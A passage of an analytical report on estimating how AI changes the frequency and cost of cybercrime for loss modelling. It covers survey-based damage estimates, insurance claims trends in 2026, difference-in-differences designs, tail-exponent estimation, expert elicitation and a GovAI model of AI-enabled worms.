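They round the result to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is a judgement. The total would be $60 billion if the worst incident were a firm's only cost, and $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an affected firm were equally bad. The 1.8 is also doubtful, because it comes from government spending being 44% of UK output, and much of that spending is pensions and benefits, not government activity that criminals can attack.

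For individuals, the team used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Breen and colleagues, which covered six crimes. Multiplying each crime's prevalence by its average loss gives $49 a person a year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this, from the 1.1% of people who lost money to it, so nearly four fifths of the estimate rests on the losses of about 110 respondents. The rest of the calculation is

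$49 × 1.25 (inflation) ÷ 30% (share of cybercrime covered) × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Lukošiūtė and colleagues make a mistake in presenting this. Their table lists the share covered as 14%, which reflects the growth of other crimes, such as cryptocurrency investment fraud, by 2024, but their formula uses the 2019 share of 30%. The printed result, $240 billion, matches neither. At 14%, individual losses would be $444 billion and the overall total about $740 billion. The figure for individual losses is close to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25, which is quoted in UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a UN report on cybercrime.

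The last part is security spending, which three market research firms put at between $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024. The team took $200 billion as a midpoint and halved it, because some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost already included in the business survey. The total is therefore $500 billion, made up of $200 billion for businesses, $200 billion for individuals and $100 billion for defence.

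The outline at the start of their report gives a different range for this total, $200 billion to $550 billion, which they never explain. Their final interval is much wider, and they show no calculation for it either, so it is best read as a judgement.

Large surveys can also go wrong when people don't answer. In *Cybercrime*, Douglas Thomas, an economist at the US standards agency NIST, estimates national losses from a 2005 survey of 36,000 American businesses, of which 8,079 responded. His estimate for 2016 is $168 billion if the businesses that didn't respond lost nothing, and $770 billion if they lost as much as those that did.

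### Damage thresholds as percentages

Several AI developers have defined a level of damage at which they would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI uses $1 billion, as does SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Against a baseline of $500 billion, an extra $100 billion of damage is a 20% increase, $10 billion is 2%, and $1 billion is 0.2%.

These percentages are as uncertain as the baseline, since a $100 billion increase is 10% if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year and 100% if it costs $100 billion. The $500 billion includes $100 billion of defence spending, which doesn't rise automatically with the number of attacks. To add $100 billion through losses alone, the other $400 billion must grow by 25%. If the average loss per attack stays the same, that requires a frequency multiplier m of 1.25, which is less than the experiments and expert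 estimates suggest. An m of 1.4 across all cybercrime would add $160 billion, although nobody has estimated m for all cybercrime.

The comparison stretches the thresholds somewhat, because developers mostly wrote them with a single catastrophe in mind, whereas cybercrime does its damage through millions of separate incidents. Lukošiūtė and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap, and that the EU's code of practice for AI developers could cover a rise in many smaller attacks. The $500 billion is also not the damage that would occur without AI. The survey of individuals predates today's AI tools, but the business survey ran in late 2024, when some criminals were already using them.

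### Why the totals can't show AI's effect

Estimates that are uncertain by a factor of 3 can still show a change in cost, because an error that multiplies every year's estimate by the same amount cancels out of the ratio between two years. At least three errors vary from year to year and can distort that ratio.

Sampling error is one reason a survey can miss a rise in the average cost of cybercrime. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 137 businesses reported a bad outcome with a cost above zero. The median cost was £940, a quarter lost more than £3,500 and a tenth lost more than £12,500. Those figures fit a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2 on the log scale. With that spread, the average of 137 losses has a standard error of about 63% of its value. To detect a 20% rise in the average cost four times out of five, DSIT would need about 21,000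 such businesses in each year's sample, which would mean surveying more than 300,000 firms. Detecting a 2% rise would take about 2 million businesses with losses, more than the 1.4 million UK businesses that have employees.

DSIT stopped publishing average costs in this edition because it doesn't consider them robust, so the calculation that produced the $200 billion estimate can't be repeated for the latest year.

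Reporting habits also change. If the share of victims who complain to the FBI rises from 10% to 12%, reported losses rise by 20% even if crime does not. The mix of crimes changes too, and a survey with a fixed list of questions misses new types. The share of cybercrime covered by Breen's six crimes fell from 30% to 14% in only five years.

Lukošiūtė and colleagues suggest choosing a set of typical attacks, weighted by the damage each type does, and watching for signs of AI use. These signs include AI-written code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the sophistication of attacks that security software records. They would also track the number of people working in fraud operations. UN estimates suggest that criminals may be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. AI could replace these workers or make each of them more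 profitable, so a change in their number would be hard to interpret. A standing panel of security specialists, researchers and economists would then judge whether damage from a type of crime had risen by, say, 20%.

In a loss model, these signs mainly help estimate u, the share of attackers who use AI, which trials can't measure. The panel would still have to estimate how many more attacks succeed.

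### What a frequency model still needs

Total damage alone isn't enough to estimate how often attacks occur. A total of $400 billion could come from 400 million losses of $1,000 or 400,000 losses of $1 million, and a firm's attack rate would be very different in the two cases. If the total rises by 20%, there could be 20% more attacks, or each attack could cost 20% more. For the example firm with ten losses a year, 20% more attacks would raise the one-in-a-thousand-year loss by about 9%, while 20% costlier attacks would raise it by 20%. A total also isn't broken down by type of attack, so a bank can't use it to separate payment fraud from ransomware.

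DSIT's survey supplies some of this, because it asks how often firms were attacked and how. The UK has about 1.42 million businesses in the survey's scope, which gives these rates:

| Event | Businesses hit in a year | Events in a year | Events per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing crime | 248,000 | 5.13 million | 3.6 |
| Other cybercrime | 38,000 | 70,000 | 0.05 |
| Fraud that followed a breach | 43,000 | 130,000 | 0.09 |

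The incidents in the last two rows don't overlap, so an average business suffers one of them about every seven years. Most phishing crimes cost nothing, and roughly a third of the victims in the other two rows reported no cost. Within the second row, hacking hit 21,000 businesses, ransomware hit 9,000, attacks that overloaded systems hit 7,000, and other malware hit 6,000.

The number of crimes per business varies far more than a Poisson distribution allows. Businesses suffered an average of 3.7 crimes each, including phishing. If crimes occurred independently at that rate, only about 2% of businesses would have had none in a year, but 81% had none. Among the victims, a third suffered one crime and 5% suffered a hundred or more. Much of this spread probably reflects differences between firms, so an insurer should allow for it in a portfolio, but it is little guide to how much one firm's count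 will vary from year to year.

A few heavily attacked firms also make the event totals unstable. SC Media UK reported that the previous edition estimated 680,000 non-phishing crimes, almost ten times the new figure, although the share of businesses affected fell only from 4% to 3%. A modeller who estimated λ from these totals would conclude that attacks had fallen by about 90%.

The share of businesses affected is much steadier than the cost data. With the survey's sample, a comparison of two years should usually detect a rise from 3% to about 5% in non-phishing crime (an m of about 1.7), or from 19% to about 23% in crime of any kind. Changes in cost have to be much larger to be detected. But the share affected won't change if AI helps criminals attack the same firms more often.

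So far the survey hasn't shown a rise. The share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack was 43% in each of the last two editions, down from 50% in the one before, and non-phishing crime among large businesses fell from 15% to 6%. However, interviewees thought phishing had become easier and more common. This is some evidence against a large m for British businesses up to 2025, unless their defences improved at the same time. The interviews ended in December 2025, before the models that can take over whole simulated networks came out.

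The survey is least useful for a large bank. It counts only the attacks that firms notice, and DSIT thinks that firms with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. It had 101 businesses in finance and insurance and 155 with 250 or more employees, a group that includes firms with over 100,000. The costs are the firms' own estimates, and where DSIT has too few cases it withholds the upper percentiles, the part of the severity distribution that determines capital. The UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* combined the survey with a KPMG database of about 1,500 costs from individual attacks. A bank would have to do something similar, using the survey as a rough guide to how often ordinary firms are hit and other records to estimate how much large firms lose.

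## Incident reports and insurance claims

Insurers learn of losses as policyholders report them and know how many policies those losses came from, so their claims data are the closest thing to a direct measurement of the attack rate. In autumn 2026, claim and incident counts rose sharply at several companies, and many people in the industry blamed AI. To turn those counts into a frequency multiplier m, a modeller first has to know how actuaries calculate a rate from claims.

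### From claims to a claim frequency

Actuaries calculate claim frequency by dividing claims by exposure, which they measure in policy-years. A policy that has run for six months by the end of December counts as half a policy-year. Suppose an insurer starts the year with 20,000 policies, ends it with 30,000, and grows steadily in between. Its exposure is 25,000 policy-years, and 375 claims give a frequency of 1.5 per hundred. If the actuary divided by the 30,000 policies in force in December, the frequency would be 1.25. If the previous year's frequency was also 1.25, this mistake would hide a 20% rise in attacks.

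Policies also differ in size. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, write the expected number of claims from policyholder i as

λᵢ = dᵢ × exp(ηᵢ + Δᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the exposure, such as the number of employees or computers, and ηᵢ is a score based on what the insurer knows about the firm. Δᵢ is a random effect that the firm shares with others in its country or sector. Given Δᵢ, the count is Poisson, but the insurer's total is overdispersed because a bad year for one sector raises the rate for all its firms.

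Claims also arrive late. Of the 4,108 new claims that NetDiligence (2025) collected from insurers, 2,417 came from events before 2024. Some of that delay comes from the way NetDiligence gathers data, but insurers also receive claims late and use past reporting patterns to correct for it. For example, if an insurer has received 240 claims for the second half of the year by 31 December, and in earlier years it had received 80% of that period's claims by that date, it expects 240/0.8 = 300 in total.

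This correction is wrong if the speed at which claims arrive changes. If 90% of claims now arrive by December, the correct total is 267, and the actuary's estimate is 12.5% too high. AI could make claims arrive sooner or later. Max Henderson, who runs incident response at the consultancy Kroll, says attacks by AI agents are loud because they touch every system at once (Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*). Victims may notice those attacks sooner. But criminals are also moving from encrypting files to quietly stealing data, which is harder to detect.

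Next, the actuary projects the rate forward. Claims from 2025 happened on average in the middle of that year, while claims on one-year policies sold during 2027 will happen on average around 1 January 2028, two and a half years later. If frequency grows by 10% a year, the actuary multiplies the 2025 rate by 1.1^2.5, or 1.27. If AI raises growth to 40% a year, the factor is 2.3. The choice of trend can matter more than all the past data. Deciding how much weight to give recent claims is a separate problem, which actuaries call credibility.

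The last adjustment is for the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, which works like a bank's recording threshold. With a median loss of €10,000 and a log standard deviation of 2, half of all losses exceed a €10,000 deductible, but only 32% exceed one of €25,000. If an insurer raises its deductible from €10,000 to €25,000, the number of claims falls by 35% even if attacks don't change. If every loss instead grows by 20% while the deductible stays at €25,000, the number of claims rises by 10%, so a change in severity looks like a change in frequency.

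### Flat in 2025, rising in 2026

Most claims data for 2025 show little sign that AI made attacks more common. The cyber insurer Coalition had 1.54 claims per hundred policies in 2025, 3% more than in 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Coalition has about 100,000 policyholders, so it had about 1,540 claims, and chance alone can move a count of that size by 7% from one year to the next.

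Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) breaks down the insurer's American claims by the policyholder's revenue:

| Claims per 100 policies, US | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 2.55 | 2.06 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| $100 million to $999 million | 12.11 | 13.04 | 5.72 | 5.16 | 6.02 | 5.22 |
| $1 billion or more | 26.16 | 22.30 | 8.91 | 9.40 | 15.16 | 9.95 |

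Chubb credits the fall in frequency between 2020 and 2022 to better security among its clients. If that is right, defence can change frequency by a factor of two or three, which is as large as most estimates of m. The figures in the 2025 column will probably rise a little, because the data end in December 2025 and some claims had yet to come in.

Some of these claims don't involve an attack. In one case Chubb describes, law firms sent a company thousands of arbitration demands over software that tracked visitors to its website, and Chubb settled them for about $6.5 million. Chubb thinks such litigation is the main reason large American firms file claims so much more often than European ones. A bank that used the claim rate for large firms as its λ would count these lawsuits as attacks.

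The insurance broker Marsh counts notifications, which are all the reports its clients make to their insurers. In the United States and Canada, notifications fell by 29% in 2025, although they began to climb again late in the year (Lerner, in *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025*). Marsh attributed the fall partly to the lack of events that hit many clients at once, as the CrowdStrike software failure and the attack on the payments processor Change Healthcare had in 2024 (Marathe (2026), in *Ransomware claims drop by one-third*). In Britain, notifications rose by 8% to a record 668, according to Marsh's *UK Cyber Claims 2025*, but a rise that small could be due to chance.

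In the first half of 2026, the frequency of claims for financial fraud and hijacked business email at Travelers, an American insurer, was 57% higher than a year earlier (Hemenway (2026), in *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*). These now make up about half of its cyber claims, so if the frequency of its other cyber claims didn't change, the overall frequency rose by about 22%. In the third quarter, the security company GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on the websites where ransomware gangs name the firms they have attacked, 75% more than a year before.

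Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, a month the industry calls "Black October", compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, said AI was behind "a significant number" of them (Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026)).

News coverage of such figures tends to mix up three questions: whether attacks became more frequent, whether AI caused the increase, and whether the rise is in attempts or in losses. The evidence for each is different, and the Marsh counts are mainly evidence about frequency.

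### How much the Marsh counts can show

The two periods are equally long, so the rate ratio is 105/48, or 2.19. If both counts are Poisson, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√(1/105 + 1/48) = 0.174

and the 95% interval runs from 2.19 × e^(−1.96 × 0.174) to 2.19 × e^(1.96 × 0.174), or from about 1.55 to 3.1. On those terms the rise is real, because two Poisson counts with the same mean would differ this much only a few times in a million.

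Clustering weakens this evidence. If each underlying cause, such as a flaw in shared software, hits five Marsh clients, the variance of the count is five times its mean. The standard error then grows by a factor of √5 to 0.39, and the interval runs from 1.02 to 4.7, so the counts are barely distinguishable from no change. One possible shared cause is a set of old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Several European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find these flaws.

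The choice of fortnights also matters, because Marsh's figures cover only two of the roughly 22 between January and the end of October. If the underlying rate had stayed flat at 76.5 incidents a fortnight (midway between the two counts), and clustering had made the variance three times the mean, the busiest fortnight would typically have had about 105 incidents and the quietest about 48. A flat year with moderate clustering could therefore produce Marsh's figures if somebody picked the highest and lowest fortnights. Nothing suggests that Marsh did this, and other firms report a steady climb through the year, but figures for two fortnights can't rule out this explanation.

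Other problems bias the ratio instead of widening its interval. Late May had nine working days to late October's ten because of an American public holiday. The number of clients has probably grown slightly. Claims Journal cites a forecast that cyber premiums will grow 6.9% in 2026, or about 3% over five months. Attacks may also be seasonal, since Marsh's British clients reported most in the second half of both 2024 and 2025.

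Reporting habits can change quickly too. Notifications in Germany rose by 22% in 2025, and Marsh's *Europe Cyber Claims Report 2025* attributes part of that rise to clients reporting more incidents as a precaution. Weeks of headlines about AI-driven attacks could plausibly lead to more precautionary reports as well. Nobody has measured the seasonal and reporting effects for Marsh's clients in 2026, so the 20% used for each below is only an illustration.

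| Adjustment, applied one after another | Rate ratio |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.19 |
| Nine working days in May, ten in October | 1.97 |
| 3% more clients | 1.91 |
| Autumn normally 20% busier than spring | 1.59 |
| Clients report 20% more of their incidents | 1.33 |

With all four adjustments, the Poisson interval is 0.94 to 1.87, which includes 1 (no change). The published ratio is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

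Comparing October 2026 with October 2025 removes seasonal effects. Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and seven gave a direct comparison with the year before (Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026)). Sygnia reported three times as many attacks. Kroll reported 72% more incidents, LevelBlue 60%, Rapid7 41% and Booz Allen Hamilton 27%, while Sophos and Huntress reported no change. The median increase was 41%.

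Incident response firms sell help to victims, and those with the most dramatic figures have the most reason to publish them. Their case counts are also limited by how many victims they have staff to help. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the whole first half of the year, so its case count is too low. Counts of requests are too high, because a victim that calls five firms before finding one with free staff is counted by all five. This may explain part of GuidePoint's fivefold rise in calls for incident responders and the threefold rise in requests at Wiz, a cloud security company.

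Incidents have probably become more frequent. Insurers, brokers and responders with different clients all saw increases in 2026, and a rise of about 40% in a year fits most of their figures better than a doubling in five months.

### A share of losses is not a frequency

*AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), from Resilience, which insures mid-sized and large companies, attributes 17.7% of the company's incurred losses in the first half of 2024 to phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud, and 85.3% in the first half of 2026. This change looks more dramatic than any of those above, and the company sees it as evidence that AI is making old methods more effective.

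Phishing and other deception caused 17.7% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% two years later, but this doesn't show that losses from deception grew. Over the same period, the share caused by incidents at vendors fell from 81.5% to 2.3%. Suppose total losses were $100 million in the first period. If losses from deception stayed at $17.7 million while all other losses shrank from $82.3 million to about $3 million, deception's share would still rise to 85.3%. With vendor losses excluded, its share fell from 96% to 87%.

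A share of losses also depends on severity, often on a handful of claims. Ransomware made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims in 2026 and 73% of its losses, so the average ransomware claim cost about 44 times as much as the average non-ransomware claim. Attacks that began with some form of deception made up 85.3% of losses, so at least 58% of all losses came from ransomware attacks that began this way. One or two such attacks could greatly change deception's share of losses even if the number of deceptions stayed the same.

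Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. In the first half of 2025, Resilience's ransomware claims fell by 53% while their average cost rose by 17% (Rosanes 2026, *Europe cyber incidents fall, but severity keeps insurers cautious*). The total cost therefore fell by 45% (0.47 × 1.17 = 0.55), a figure that hides both changes, as the survey totals do. To estimate m, a modeller needs the number of claims of each type.

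### Whether AI caused the rise

Resilience also reported that none of its losses in the first half of 2026 came from an AI-specific attack vector, such as manipulation of a company's own AI system or an attack carried out by an AI agent. This is no evidence that m is 1, because Resilience records an attack as phishing even if the criminal used AI to write a better fraudulent email.

Claims systems rarely record whether the attacker used AI. The insurer needs to know what happened, what it cost and whether the policy covers it, and the answers seldom depend on the attacker's tools. The victim usually can't tell whether AI was used. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes an employee who joins a video call with what appears to be the chief executive of the parent company. If the employee then sends money, the claim would naturally be labeled transfer fraud.

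Allianz, the German insurer, has found that most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI's part in claims, and that losses involving it end up under cyber, directors' liability or product liability (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). It is developing a way to classify AI-related losses by cause. Of its four categories, a frequency model needs "AI-accelerated loss", which covers deepfake fraud and automated attacks.

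The FBI put the cost of AI-related cybercrime to Americans at $893 million in 2025, about 5% of the $16.6 billion that victims reported for all cybercrime in 2024. The true share could be far higher, because the FBI's complaint data depend on victims noticing the AI and mentioning it. Counts of attacks by criminals who use AI can also rise when the total number of attacks doesn't. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by such adversaries, but if the share of criminals using AI went from 20% to 38%, that alone would produce a rise of about 90%.

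Even perfect records of AI use wouldn't give m directly, because an attack that involved AI might have succeeded without it. In the earlier worked example, 40% of attackers adopt AI and each then causes twice as many losses. For every 100 losses before, there are now 60 from attackers without AI and 80 from those with it. AI is involved in 80 of the 140 losses (57%), but only 40 of the 140 (29%) would not have happened without it. An insurer that treated all 80 as caused by AI would calculate m as 140/60, or 2.3, when the true value is 1.4. If its investigators recognised AI in only one in five of the 80 cases, and it treated those 16 as caused by AI, it would calculate 140/124, or 1.13.

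Something other than AI may also explain part of the rise. Henderson points out that extortionists no longer need encryption software, which used to be one of the hardest things for a criminal group to build. Among Marsh's British clients, the share of extortion claims involving encryption fell from 70% in 2021 to 24% in 2025. That shift began before AI agents could do much, and it makes extortion easier for new criminals whether or not they use AI. Henderson does credit AI with bringing in lone attackers, and Kroll has worked on "over a dozen" attacks by AI agents, each of which began with an automated account that had too many privileges.

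AI can also raise the attack rate without any attacker using it, if defenders' tools find flaws faster than companies can fix them. So far this doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. In November, Coalition's head in Australia said the surge in flaws found by AI had not led to the claims the market expected (Wood 2026, *Cyber insurance claims have not followed AI vulnerability spike*).

### Attempts, incidents and losses

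A loss model needs the number of events that cost money, but much of what rose in 2026 comes earlier in an attack. At Rapid7 the number of incidents rose by 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level. A firm could therefore see more break-ins without more large losses, either because AI mostly helps with small attacks or because responders now stop more attacks early. Sophos, by contrast, had as many incidents as a year before but 23% more billable hours, which suggests that each incident took more work.

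Claims data are a closer but imperfect measure of losses. Of the claims Coalition closed, 64% cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket. Travelers' fraud claims are better evidence of losses because money has usually been lost when one is filed. Travelers also reports that severity has risen about 30% since 2023.

Ransomware gangs' lists of victims are harder to interpret. Gangs mostly name firms that haven't paid, so the lists grow when victims become less willing to pay. Marsh finds that payment rates are falling in Britain. If the share of victims who pay dropped from 40% to 25%, the share who end up on a list would rise from 60% to 75%, and the number of listed victims would grow by 25% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Criminals also make false claims. When Resilience investigated a criminal forum post claiming a break-in to a client's main database, it found no stolen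 data and no administrator access.

In July, before the autumn surge, William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, called autonomous ransomware "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses" (Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*). The Reuters figures since then are evidence of more incidents, but the claims from those incidents will take months to arrive and settle.

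### A better comparison

An insurer could separate AI's effect from most of these distortions with data that it already holds. It would sort claims into types of attack that AI plausibly helps with, such as impersonation fraud and the exploitation of known software flaws, and types that it doesn't, such as stolen laptops or theft by employees. Then it would compare how each group changed when criminals gained access to more capable AI. Economists call this difference-in-differences. The model for the claim rate of type g in month t is

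ln λ(g, t) = α(g) + β(t) + δ × A(g, t)

where α(g) is the usual level for that type of claim and β(t) is whatever affects all types in that month, such as the season, new reporting rules or a wave of nervousness among clients. A(g, t) is 1 for the types that AI helps, once the better AI is available, and 0 otherwise. The estimate of m for those types is e^δ. Lopez and colleagues recommend monthly or quarterly periods instead of annual ones for a risk that changes this fast, which suits this design.

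Suppose that, on the same exposure, claims of the first kind rise from 600 to 900 and claims of the second kind, the comparison group, rise from 400 to 440. The first kind grew by a factor of 1.5 and the second by a factor of 1.1, so the estimate of m is 1.5/1.1, or 1.36. If the counts are Poisson, the 95% interval is from about 1.15 to 1.6.

A large cyber insurer could achieve that. Coalition's 110,000 policyholders would produce about 1,700 claims a year at its 2025 rate, and hijacked email and transfer fraud made up 58% of claims, according to Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). If the other 42% could serve as the comparison group, two half-years would be enough to detect an m of about 1.3 four times out of five. But many of those other claims are for ransomware, which AI also helps, so the usable comparison group would be smaller. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026)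 takes a step toward identifying such a group by separating the types of claim where AI has caused spikes from those where it hasn't yet.

The result depends heavily on choosing a comparison group that would have moved in parallel without AI. For example, an analyst might use Chubb's figures to test Altman's argument that when an attack costs almost nothing to run, gangs will attack small firms that were never worth their time. Among Chubb's American clients, the small firms' rate was multiplied by 1.15 from 2024 to 2025 and the large firms' rate by 0.66, which gives an m of 1.75. Starting from 2023 instead gives 1.22. The difference comes almost entirely from a spike among large firms in 2024, the year of the CrowdStrike failure and the Change Healthcare attack, and has nothing to do with AI. The analyst could have caught the problem by checking whether the two groups moved together for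 several years beforehand.

The estimate of m will also be too high if criminals give up other crimes for AI-assisted fraud, because the comparison group then shrinks. It will be too low if AI helps a little with the crimes in the comparison group as well. If banks use AI to block fraud over the same period, the method measures the effect that remains after those defences. This is an advantage for a loss model, because a bank's own losses are also net of its defences, as long as the banks' defences are similar to those of the insurer's clients.

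The change in AI is hard to date because criminals don't all get a new model on its release day, and the best models they can run without safeguards are some months behind the leading ones. An analyst can fix several candidate dates in advance and check whether the jump appears after those and not before, or look for places where AI should matter more. Blake Feldman, who works on incident response at the legal services company Integreon, says that AI has removed the language barriers that used to give attackers away. If so, impersonation fraud should have risen more in countries such as Japan than in English-speaking ones, and an insurer with clients in both could test that on claims it has already paid.

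## Scenarios for rare and very large attacks

Insurers see hundreds of ordinary claims a year, enough to measure a rate, but the attacks that would dominate a bank's worst year are too rare for that. If losses above some size struck a firm once every seven years on average, it would still have about a 6% chance of going 20 years without one, so a history without such losses is weak evidence that the risk is low. Most of that history also dates from before criminals had capable AI. A modeller can extrapolate from the losses on record, or describe a specific disaster and estimate how often it would happen.

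### How heavy the tail of cyber losses is

The old data on operational losses of all kinds gave a tail exponent *a* between about 0.7 and 1.7, where smaller values mean a heavier tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) found lower values for cyber losses alone, using a commercial database from Advisen that lists 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 of these events, fewer than 3%, had a loss figure and the victim's revenue and number of employees.

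To estimate a, they used the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest losses and measures how far above the next largest loss they lie, on average, on a log scale:

1/a ≈ (1/k) × Σ ln(Xᵢ / u), over the k largest losses Xᵢ, where u is the next largest

If the average distance is 2, a is 0.5. For most industries and types of event, the estimates of a were below 0.5. Values this low imply an infinite average loss, which the researchers thought could put the insurability of cyber risk in doubt. By the earlier rule that the 99.9% quantile grows as m^(1/a), doubling the attack rate when a is 0.5 would quadruple the quantile.

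These estimates depend heavily on how many losses count as the tail. Among financial firms in the Advisen data, the middle half of losses ran from about $11,600 to $1.39 million. A lognormal distribution with that spread has a standard deviation of about 3.5 on the log scale. For losses drawn from that distribution, the Hill estimator gives about 0.36 when it uses the largest half, 0.60 with the largest tenth and 0.84 with the largest hundredth. Every lognormal has a finite mean, so an estimate below 0.5 may only mean that it included too many ordinary losses. For phishing and several other types of event, Malavasi and colleagues fitted their tail model to every recorded loss.

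The choice of method matters as much. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, applied several estimators to the same database. For financial firms, six of them gave tail exponents from 0.11 to 0.28, and another gave a value close to zero. All six use the smallest recorded loss, $10, as the start of the tail, and the results can't describe real losses. With an exponent of 0.28, the median loss would be about $120, but the actual median was about $98,000. With 0.11, one loss in a hundred would exceed $50 billion billion, but the largest of the 1,027 on record was $460 million.

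Records of the largest losses are also the least reliable. Peters and colleagues note that totals of a billion dollars or more are often rounded and less specific, and combine items that are hard to measure, such as fines, legal fees and lost income. They therefore also tried estimators that discard the largest losses, and the results again varied widely. Depending on the method, insurance prices ranged from affordable to prohibitive.

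*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) cites a study that found that over 5,000 peer-reviewed papers on cyber risk used fewer than 100 datasets between them, so more papers don't necessarily bring more evidence. These data also can't show whether AI makes the tail heavier by changing the mix of attacks. Malavasi and colleagues compared a single severity model for all types of event with a separate model for each type, and a statistical test did not show which was closer to the truth. A modeller can safely assume a heavy tail but not a particular exponent, and should check how the results change across several exponents.

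### Turning "once in 20 years" into a distribution

Because the data are so scarce, some researchers prefer expert judgement for rare and severe attacks. Banks routinely used it in the scenario analysis that Basel II required. In a typical workshop, managers and specialists agree on a detailed event, such as ransomware that stops a bank's payments for five days, and add up what it would cost in lost income, compensation, repairs and fines. The facilitator then asks either how often they expect a loss of at least $50 million or what size of loss they expect to be exceeded once in 20 years. The return period is the average time between losses of at least a given size.

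An answer of "once in 20 years, at least $50 million" fixes one point on the distribution:

λ × P(X > $50 million) = 1/20

The example firm has ten losses a year, so P(X > $50 million) must be 0.005 for a single loss to match the experts' estimate of one such loss every 20 years. Under the firm's fitted lognormal, losses of that size occur about once in 106 years. To match the experts without moving the median, the modeller has to raise the log standard deviation from 2 to 2.41. This raises the approximate 99.9% quantile of annual loss from $170 million to $790 million.

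Two expert estimates are enough to determine a Pareto tail. If experts expect a loss of at least $50 million once in 20 years and at least $200 million once in 100 years, the loss quadruples while its frequency falls by a factor of five, so the tail exponent is a = ln 5 / ln 4 = 1.16. Extending this tail to once in 1,000 years gives a loss of about $1.45 billion. If the second estimate were $150 million, a would be 1.46 and the thousand-year loss about $720 million. Few people could defend choosing one of these estimates over the other, but the lower one roughly halves the thousand-year loss.

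The same questions can supply the frequency multiplier m for large losses. The facilitator asks for the return period first assuming attackers have no help from AI, then assuming a particular level of AI ability. If the answer goes from once in 20 years to once in eight, m is 2.5 for losses of that size. This avoids the long conversion from test results to losses, but relies on the expert's intuition instead.

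That intuition has well-known weaknesses:

- People tend to overrate events that they can easily remember, so estimates jump after an attack makes the news.
- They stay close to whatever number they saw first, which in an annual exercise is usually last year's answer.
- A detailed story can seem more likely than the broader category it belongs to, although it can't be.
- Few people have any feel for the difference between once in 100 years and once in 1,000.
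- Some misread the return period itself. A once-in-20-years loss has about a 5% chance of happening next year, and a 36% chance of not happening in the next 20.

Managers may also have a reason to give low answers if their business has to carry the capital. A facilitator can reduce these problems by collecting answers privately before any discussion, and by asking the question both ways round and comparing the answers.

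### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, GovAI, July 2026) examines one such scenario in detail. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from one computer to another. The report covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

Halstead and Righetti think most attackers can't release such a worm because they can't develop what the two call an "elite exploit", code that takes control of software installed on more than 10 million systems without the victim doing anything. Before 2005, hobbyists and lone hackers regularly released worms that reached huge numbers of computers. Software companies then improved their security, and since 2009 the only large worms in the dataset that the report uses are WannaCry and NotPetya. Both followed within months of a leak of exploits that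 the US National Security Agency had developed. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, which also suggests that they are hard to make, since the supply would push prices down if lone hackers could produce them.

The model divides attackers into five classes. For each class i it multiplies the chance that its members are able to launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them is willing, which gives pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then

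P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying this by the damage gives the expected annual damage from the year's first attack. These are the two researchers' own median estimates without further progress in AI:

| Attackers | At least one is willing | Able to develop the exploit | Able to do the rest | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
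| Professional hackers working alone | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| Ten-person expert teams | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.1% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

Combining the last column gives about 4% a year. If a worm did $30 billion of damage, the expected damage would be about $1.3 billion a year. The people most willing to attack lack the ability, and most of those who have it hold back because they fear retaliation or damage to their own side.

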